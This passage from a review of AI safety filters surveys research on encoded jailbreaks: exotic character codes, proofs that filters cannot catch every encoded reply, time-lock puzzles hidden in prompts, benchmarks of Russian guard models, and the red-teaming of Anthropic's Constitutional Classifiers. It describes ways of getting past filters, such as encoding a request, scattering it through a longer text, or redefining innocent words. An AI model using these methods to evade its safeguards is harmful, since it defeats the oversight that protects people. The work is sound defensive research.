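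Filter A's results don't prove that it can't read the format. A language-model judge might decode the text and still pass it because its training paired the "unsafe" label only with plain English. As with chat models, a multiple-choice reading test would help show whether the judge can read the format. Keyword lists don't raise this question because they don't decode anything.

In their study of look-alike characters, Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who measure false alarms only on plain harmless text don't know the false-alarm rate under the conditions the filter is meant for. Filter C would pass such a check, since it blocks only 4% of plain harmless requests.

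### Text that looks meaningless to people

Erziev (2025), in *À la recherche du sens perdu*, found that a defender who wanted to decode every known format before filtering would need a very long list of formats. Erziev wrote one harmless instruction, to say "abracadabra", in up to 4,342 sets of unusual characters, including Byzantine musical notation. People would see rows of random symbols. Erziev counted a model as understanding the instruction if its reply contained something close to "abracadabra".

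Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood 301 of these codes without a hint that the text was encoded. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the same company, missed 236 of those 301, and GPT-4o missed 295. Erziev tried each prompt only once and tested some models on only part of the set, so the true differences may be smaller. Even so, a filter built from a smaller or different model would probably miss many codes that the guarded model can read. Erziev tested no filters but expects those not based on language models to become obsolete.

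The models' own safety training held up fairly well. Encoding a harmful request rarely got a harmful answer unless Erziev added other jailbreak methods. For codes like these, the guarded model may judge the request better than its filter does. Erziev suggests that developers may have to use a model to check itself, but warns that models tend to favour their own output.

### When any reply could be in code

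Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, ask whether a filter can ever reliably judge a reply by its meaning. They start from the idea that a filter that forbids a text x should also forbid any encoded version g(x) that the user knows how to decode, where g is a reversible change such as a cipher.

They also assume that the model can apply any g the user describes, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can undo. They prove from these assumptions that the filter must permit every reply or none. Suppose it permits a bread recipe and forbids instructions for a weapon. Some reversible code turns the instructions into the recipe. The recipe could therefore be the instructions in code, so the filter has to forbid it too. The same argument applies to every text the filter permits.

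The theorem covers the worst case. A user who wants weapon instructions doesn't know what the instructions will say, so can't choose a code that turns them into a bread recipe. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the user needs a general-purpose code, and most such codes produce strange-looking text. Models also make mistakes when they encode text, although a tool that runs programs can encode it exactly.

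The proof doesn't rule out a filter that catches most of the codes people actually use, or one that sees how the code was set up. The model has to learn the code, often from the prompt, so a filter that reads the prompt and reply together may have the information that the theorem assumes the filter lacks.

The theorem applies only to replies. For inputs, Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide what every possible program will do. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter can judge every prompt correctly. They note that this result doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, though checking what programs do is also hard in practice. Neither proof applies to a keyword filter, because it checks only for patterns, but encoded text may not contain those patterns. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the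 problem as one of computer security, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a result about prompts that depends directly on the filter being weaker than the model. It uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver has to compute

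r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The solver has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Cryptographers believe anyone who doesn't know the primes has no shortcut, even with many computers working in parallel.

A toy example uses n = 3 × 11 = 33, r = 2 and t = 5. Squaring r five times mod 33 gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes, so they can compute (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20 and reduce the exponent from 2⁵ = 32 to 12, its remainder when divided by 20. The answer is then 2¹² mod 33, which is also 4. With a huge n and a large t, this shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

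Ball and colleagues lock a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, then hide the puzzle in the apparently random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. They construct a model that recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, a filter cannot distinguish these harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model.

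This proves that such a model can exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. Existing models weren't built to search prompts for hidden puzzles. The theorem therefore doesn't show that filters must fail on ordinary ciphers, which often take little computation to decode. It also doesn't cover a filter that has as much computing power as the model or uses the model's internal activations.

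Ball and colleagues extend the result in three ways, each with its own conditions:

- If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, no efficient filter can detect the harmful prompts, even one with more computing power than the model.
- Some harmful replies can also escape every efficient filter, but only where harm is hard to judge from the text itself. A plainly worded weapon recipe isn't such a case.
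- A filter that rewrites prompts can fail too, provided that someone can build a watermark (a hidden mark in text) that survives the same rewriting.

They conclude that developers can't make a model safe with external filters alone. The theorems support the claim that such filters can't guarantee safety, but experiments are needed to measure how often real filters fail.

### Fifteen filters on altered Russian text

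*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compares 15 language-model filters on harmful and harmless Russian requests, both as normally written and after eight kinds of change, including respelling in another alphabet, inserting symbols and typing with the wrong keyboard layout. It is one of the few filter comparisons that include altered harmless text. The table shows seven of the filters, and "gap" means the harm gap calculated from blocks instead of refusals.

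| Filter (parameters) | Harmful missed (%): normal → altered | Harmless blocked (%): normal → altered | Gap (points): normal → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 8 → 15 | 3 → 5 | 89 → 80 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 14 → 21 | 7 → 12 | 79 → 67 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 10 → 21 | 3 → 3 | 87 → 76 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6B) | 12 → 31 | 3 → 5 | 85 → 64 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6B) | 5 → 13 | 2 → 13 | 93 → 74 |
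| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 43 → 38 | 2 → 8 | 55 → 54 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 38 → 16 | 7 → 24 | 55 → 60 |

Twelve of the 15 filters missed more harmful requests when the text was altered. In the Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard families, the smallest version lost more of its gap than the largest, which is consistent with small filters reading altered text less well. The larger versions are slower, though. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version took about 153 milliseconds per check, compared with 37 for the smallest.

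Llama Guard 4 missed far fewer altered harmful requests than normal ones, but it also blocked more than three times as many harmless ones.

These averages probably understate the effect of a stronger disguise, since the eight changes included mild ones such as lowercasing the text. The normal and altered sets also had different mixes of requests. Qwen3Guard's F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, rose from 0.80 to 0.89 on altered text even though the rates of both errors increased, which is possible only because harmful requests made up a larger share of the altered set.

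Oblakov and colleagues work for the company that makes HiveTraceGuard-Pro and used the same Russian test set while developing it, so the comparison is independent only for the other 14 filters. HiveTraceGuard-Pro was also trained on five of the eight changes, applied to both harmful and harmless examples. That may explain why it missed the fewest altered harmful requests, but it still blocked 13% of the altered harmless ones. It blocked the most harmless requests, 26%, when the text was typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Russian speakers make this mistake whenever they forget to switch layouts, so these false alarms would affect ordinary users.

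### Flagging a code without reading it

A filter can also look for signs of encoding and ignore the meaning. Zychlinski and Kainan measure the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers give common words a single token but break encoded text into short pieces. In their example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English, or 4.8 characters per token, and 294 tokens in a Caesar cipher, or 2.1. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, they flag anything below 2.92.

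On about 120,000 English prompts, either plain or in one of five encodings, this method distinguished plain from encoded text with at least 99.7% accuracy. It adds almost no computation because the system has to tokenize the text anyway. But the prompts were ordinary, and flagging a harmless encoded prompt counted as a success. A company that blocked everything flagged would behave like Filter C. The method is better suited to deciding which texts need decoding or a check that takes more computation. It also has trouble telling encoded English from ordinary Chinese or Arabic, so Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer to identify text in other scripts.

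### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters are trained on transformed examples and check both the prompt and the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a written list of what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model writes harmful and harmless examples for each category. The researchers then make more examples by translating these, rewording them and applying known jailbreak methods.

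They train an input classifier and an output classifier on this data. They also train the input classifier to block attempts to set up a coded conversation. The output classifier estimates after each token whether the full reply will be harmful, and stops the reply if the score gets too high.

In the first prototype, the filters and the guarded model were all versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the filters weren't weaker than the model in the way Ball and colleagues assume. Human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with methods including encodings and text in images. None found a method that worked on all ten. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a real product.

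A later version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for the filters. The researchers tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from methods and transformations absent from the filters' training data. The guarded system blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more compute. Training on more kinds of transformation generally made the filters more robust. This result is more encouraging than Peng and colleagues' finding that refusals learned on one letter code hardly transferred to others. But the attempts included many kinds of jailbreak, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how well the filters handle new codes.

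Further testing produced replies whose harmful meaning was clear only to someone who had seen the prompt, because the prompt had given innocent words a second meaning (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The output classifier saw only the reply. Other attacks scattered a request through a longer text so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. Such methods can make the model much less useful. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%.

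Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. To reduce computation, the final system first runs a probe on the guarded model's activations and sends only the 5.5% of traffic that the probe flags to a separate classifier. The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions.

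| System | Computing cost of the filters (original = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

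The fall in compute is large and clear, but the evidence for better robustness is weaker because the counts are so small. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the original system's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be luck. The two systems also guarded different models, which makes their rates harder to compare. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such methods against the two-classifier version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

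Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The rebuilt original system in the table, which refused 0.073%, is a closer comparison. All of these rates come from ordinary traffic, which probably contains very few encoded requests, so they don't measure how often the filters would block a harmless encoded request.

The probe may narrow the gap between what the filter and the model can read, because it uses the guarded model's own activations. If the model decodes a request while answering, the probe has access to the result, whereas an external filter would have to decode the text itself. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between the probe and an external classifier than between two external classifiers, and that combining the probe with an external classifier worked better than using either alone. Like other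 probes, however, it may not work on formats missing from its training data.
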